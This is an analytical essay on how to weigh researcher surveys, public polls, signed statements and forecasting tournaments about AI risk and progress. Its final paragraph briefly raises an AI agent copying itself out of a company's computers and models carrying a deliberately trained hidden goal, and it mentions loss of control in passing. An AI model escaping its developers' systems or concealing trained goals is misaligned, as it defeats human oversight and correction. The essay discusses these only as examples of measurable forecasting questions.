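In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 replies. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 87 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. Nine percent thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 percent of the British public in a 2023 survey.

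The UCL team also asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the answers by topic. The most common was malicious use (11 percent), followed by misuse (10 percent), misinformation (9 percent) and the effect on jobs (7 percent). About 3 percent named existential risk, and 4 percent named the problem of keeping AI under control or in line with human values. The range of these worries fits O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology". But the answers show only what each respondent worries about most, not how probable they think a disaster is, so someone who named misinformation may still think there is a real chance of disaster.

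An earlier survey, run in 2023 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, did ask researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Half of those who answered the basic version of the question gave a chance of 5 percent or more. This is consistent with the UCL result, since a researcher could give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fake news.

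Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special access to the future. Katja Grace, who led AI Impacts' 2023 survey, replies in the organisation's *FAQ* that only 4 percent of the people UCL invited ended up in UCL's results, compared with 15 percent for her survey. UCL reports 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started its survey.

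Even a 15 percent response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If half of the people who replied put the risk at 5 percent or more, they make up about 7.5 percent of those invited. Without information about those who didn't reply, the true share of everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. Some researchers declined because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that he didn't take part because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

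Grace has fairly good evidence that the result did not come from worried people replying more often. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much expertise. Five percent is also a natural answer for people who doubt that something will happen but don't want to rule it out.

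The survey is more useful, as Grace stresses, for refuting the claim that nobody in the field takes the risk of extinction seriously. She calls its estimates rough and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

A newer survey suggests that unease has spread. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. But slowing and stopping are very different policies, and a researcher may want to slow development because of worries about unemployment or hacking, without expecting extinction.

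### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The researchers gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116, although the two dates should be close because occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, cites this gap as a sign of how strongly framing affects the results.

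In 2022, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be doing every task by 2060. A year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it was reasonable for researchers to revise their forecasts in response. But changing the wording of the question moved the date five times as far as that year of rapid progress did.

The answers about extinction contain a smaller inconsistency. The median estimate was 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10 percent when the question covered only cases in which people fail to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes, so the second estimate should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the more specific scenario probably made the danger easier to imagine.

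A result can change again when somebody summarises it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) monthly survey of a panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. FRI asked them what share of the panel would later say that AI progress by 2030 had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23 percent, which FRI first reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. These claims are different, because somebody who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. A reader pointed out the problem in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), and FRI corrected its report.

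### Which experts?

The choice of experts can matter more than the wording. In 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median expert put it at 3 percent. The participants had months to debate, but most of the gap remained.

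The audience described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is at the other extreme. Before the event, held at Harvard, attendees answered a slightly modified question from the AI Impacts survey, and their median estimate of the risk was about 50 percent. These people had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, but someone who wanted to report that "informed people" put the risk at even odds could still cite them.

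Views within the same field also differ by employer. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies that this automation would cause explosive growth.

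Company staff may expect faster growth because they see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does. They may also have joined because they expected it, and they own shares that rise in value if investors expect it too. Staff would give the same answers in an interview under either explanation, so interviews cannot show which is right. Recording dated predictions from both groups and comparing them later would help.

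### What the public thinks

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a late September poll of 2,140 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both main parties chose "too quickly", with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans giving that answer.

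The same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. Only 24 percent had some or a lot of trust in the companies' leaders.

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that chose their participants at random. Random selection matters because anyone can join the panels used for many online polls, and some people who join give careless or false answers. One such poll suggested that 20 percent of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3 percent.

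All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the size of the gap depended on the answers offered. Pew included a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 percent chose, while 52 percent were more concerned and 9 percent more excited. In March, Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, and 55 percent said more harm and 34 percent more good. A newspaper could therefore cite a good survey to report that either a tenth or a third of Americans were positive about AI.

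Roser concludes from the 73 percent figure that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is fair if "a risk" includes a very small one. A parent could reasonably be very concerned about AI killing everybody whether they thought the chance was one in 1,000 or one in two. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm on their own.

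Answers about what to do may also depend on how the options are worded. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent preferred to slow down, while 30 percent chose to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. Some of that 30 percent might well have rejected an option to stop without that condition.

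Public concern about AI has not closely followed what the technology can do. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of U.S. adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, although the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. People may have reacted to the arrival of chatbots and the news about them, and then made up their minds.

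Politics may be starting to affect how people answer polls about AI. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figure was 61 percent for liberals and 44 percent for conservatives. Both groups saw the same advances in AI, so the advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. If this continues, polls about AI will increasingly measure which party people trust.

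Polls are good evidence of what voters will accept, so a government deciding how fast AI should develop has good reason to consult them. But they add little to what we know about the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because hardly any respondents have evidence about it that researchers lack.

### What a signature shows

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People often cite the statement as proof that experts agree AI could cause human extinction.

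The statement shows that prominent researchers were willing to associate themselves publicly with the concern, which makes it hard to dismiss as science fiction that no serious scientist believes. But the statement contains no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both sign it.

We also can't work out from a list of signatures what share of researchers hold a view, whereas a survey is at least an attempt to measure it. About 350 people signed at first. O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who had published AI papers over a period of about four years, so even if every signer had been one of them, the signers would have made up about 0.2 percent. The other 99.8 percent didn't necessarily disagree, since most of them were probably never invited to sign.

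Signatures from company heads are harder to interpret. A tobacco executive who says cigarettes are dangerous is more believable than one who says they are safe, because the admission could cost the company money. The same reasoning suggests taking the AI executives seriously. Critics reply that a warning about extinction also advertises how powerful the product is and may encourage rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. If executives had reasons to sign whether or not they believed the statement, their signatures are weak evidence that they believe it and even weaker evidence that it is true.

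In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry. A list this varied is good evidence that the proposal appeals across political lines, but signatories without expertise in AI, such as Prince Harry, don't strengthen the technical case for it.

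People can support this ban without believing that superintelligence would probably be fatal, as long as they think developers should have to show it is safe before building it. The statement makes agreement a condition for going ahead, so the reasons for that agreement matter. Scientists could agree because they had solved the problem of control, or because the sceptics had left the field or taken jobs at the companies. And if nobody can gather convincing evidence of safety without first building a superintelligence, the condition would amount to a permanent ban, which some signers would welcome but others might not.

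The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research for its claims, so a reader can check whether evidence supports a point of agreement. The experts who helped shape the report did not necessarily endorse every sentence. It also reports that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, so quoting it as evidence that scientists expect a catastrophe, or that they have ruled one out, misrepresents it.

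Warnings from individuals raise a similar problem. In September 2026, after a researcher at Anthropic warned of human extinction, other well-known figures backed the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has studied the problem for many years, so a change in his view is worth noticing. But when one warning prompts several others in the same week, they are not independent discoveries. Journalists are also unlikely to write about a researcher whose level of worry hasn't changed since last year.

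### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made forecasts about the near future as well as about 2100, so some of their forecasts can now be scored. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate across those 38 questions, which covered climate change, nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI.

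The two groups were not equally accurate about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts of AI's results on three standard tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

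| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. By Bayes's rule, the olympiad result alone favours the experts' view of AI by a factor of 3.7 (8.6 ÷ 2.3). Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this greatly overstates the evidence. All four results are explained by language models improving faster than expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

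Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that the future will resemble the past and that dramatic events are rare. These assumptions work badly when something starts growing quickly, and most people in 2022 had not yet used a chatbot like ChatGPT, which came out a month after the tournament ended.

### Newer forecasts

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. AI had apparently made five years of expected progress in a few months, although the problems change over time, so a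 later set could be harder.

FRI's experts were also divided about mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2025 a quarter of them gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30 percent. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI.

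The cautious quarter may still have reasoned well, since things with a 30 percent chance happen quite often. The ratio in favour of the bolder quarter is only 2.7 (81 ÷ 30). The timing counts more against the cautious quarter, because the proof came 14 years before the deadline. Experts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also agreed that AI could not solve problems requiring novel insight, and the proof made that view out of date within a year.

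The panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society when surveyed in April and May 2026 than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Good forecasters revise their forecasts after new evidence. But if the revisions keep going in the same direction, the forecasters are probably still not adjusting enough, because an accurate forecast should be as likely to move down as up.

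Not every group has been too cautious. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran a survey asking people to predict the year's AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the results, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* sums them up. The combined forecast was about right on models' test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how important the public would consider AI as an issue. People who choose to fill in such a survey probably follow AI closely, which may explain why they did better on test scores and why they overestimated how much the public would care.

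### Predictions that were too fast

Some early predictions about AI were too bold, although the record since 2022 alone might suggest that the boldest forecast is always the safest. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still could not reliably recognise a cup.

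Experts have made similar mistakes with modern AI. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than humans within five years. AI did become good at finding some diseases in images, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also talk to doctors, deal with unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

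Recent predictions of slow progress have failed mostly on tasks a computer can grade, such as mathematics problems and programming. Hinton and Musk expected AI to take over work in hospitals and on roads sooner than it has. In both places mistakes can have serious consequences and other people have to cooperate, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes longer than invention. But Simon also expected success too soon in chess, where a computer can easily check the result. And in 2025 AI companies' revenue grew faster than forecasters expected, although revenue depends on adoption.

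Lists of failed predictions prove little by themselves, because anyone can collect a dozen for either side and leave out the successes. A tournament avoids this by fixing its questions in advance and counting every answer. The tournament's figures also combine many people's judgments, so they are better evidence about experts in general than Simon's prediction, which came from one man.

### How much this agreement is worth

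Large surveys can look more informative than they are. The 2,778 researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey responded separately, but they read the same papers, use the same models and follow many of the same arguments. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of only 0.2, their average is about as accurate as the average of five independent judges. The survey then measures precisely what researchers think, but their average could still be far from the truth.

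Agreement between groups with different backgrounds and interests should count for more. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5 percent among researchers in industry and in universities, and among those who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia. One group's financial interests are unlikely to explain all of these results. In the UCL survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, as one would expect from their interests. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, since their funding depends on people taking the danger seriously.

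These experts most clearly fail to meet the feedback condition. Someone who predicts a test score finds out within a year or two whether the prediction was right. Nobody has found out whether an estimate of a 5 percent chance of extinction was too high, and nobody would be left to learn from it if extinction happened.

If humanity reaches 2100 without AI having wiped it out, that would be only weak evidence about which group forecast better. The experts in the tournament gave this outcome a 97 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 99.62 percent, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters would be only 1.03 (99.62 ÷ 97). Someone who had trusted both groups equally would move from 50 percent to about 51 percent in favour of the superforecasters.

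The experts gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction than the superforecasters and were also less wrong about near-term AI progress. This is some reason to trust the experts about extinction where the disagreement is about speed. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely mainly because powerful AI was many decades away should now think it more likely. But the chance of extinction also depends on what goals training gives an AI, whether developers notice problems in time, and how governments respond, and predicting scores on MATH doesn't test a forecaster's judgment about any of these.

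The tournament's data do not support the shortcut of following the best forecasters either. The Forecasting Research Institute found little connection between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and how high they put the long-term risks. If accurate forecasters had tended to give much higher or lower estimates than the rest, that would have been at least a clue, but there were accurate forecasters on both sides.

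Better evidence could come from forecasts of events that matter more than a test score but fall short of catastrophe. Forecasters could predict whether an AI agent will copy itself out of a company's computers before 2030, or whether developers will be able to remove a hidden goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model. People who expect a catastrophe and people who don't should give different answers to at least some of these questions. If all their answers are the same, the outcomes won't show which group is right about catastrophe.
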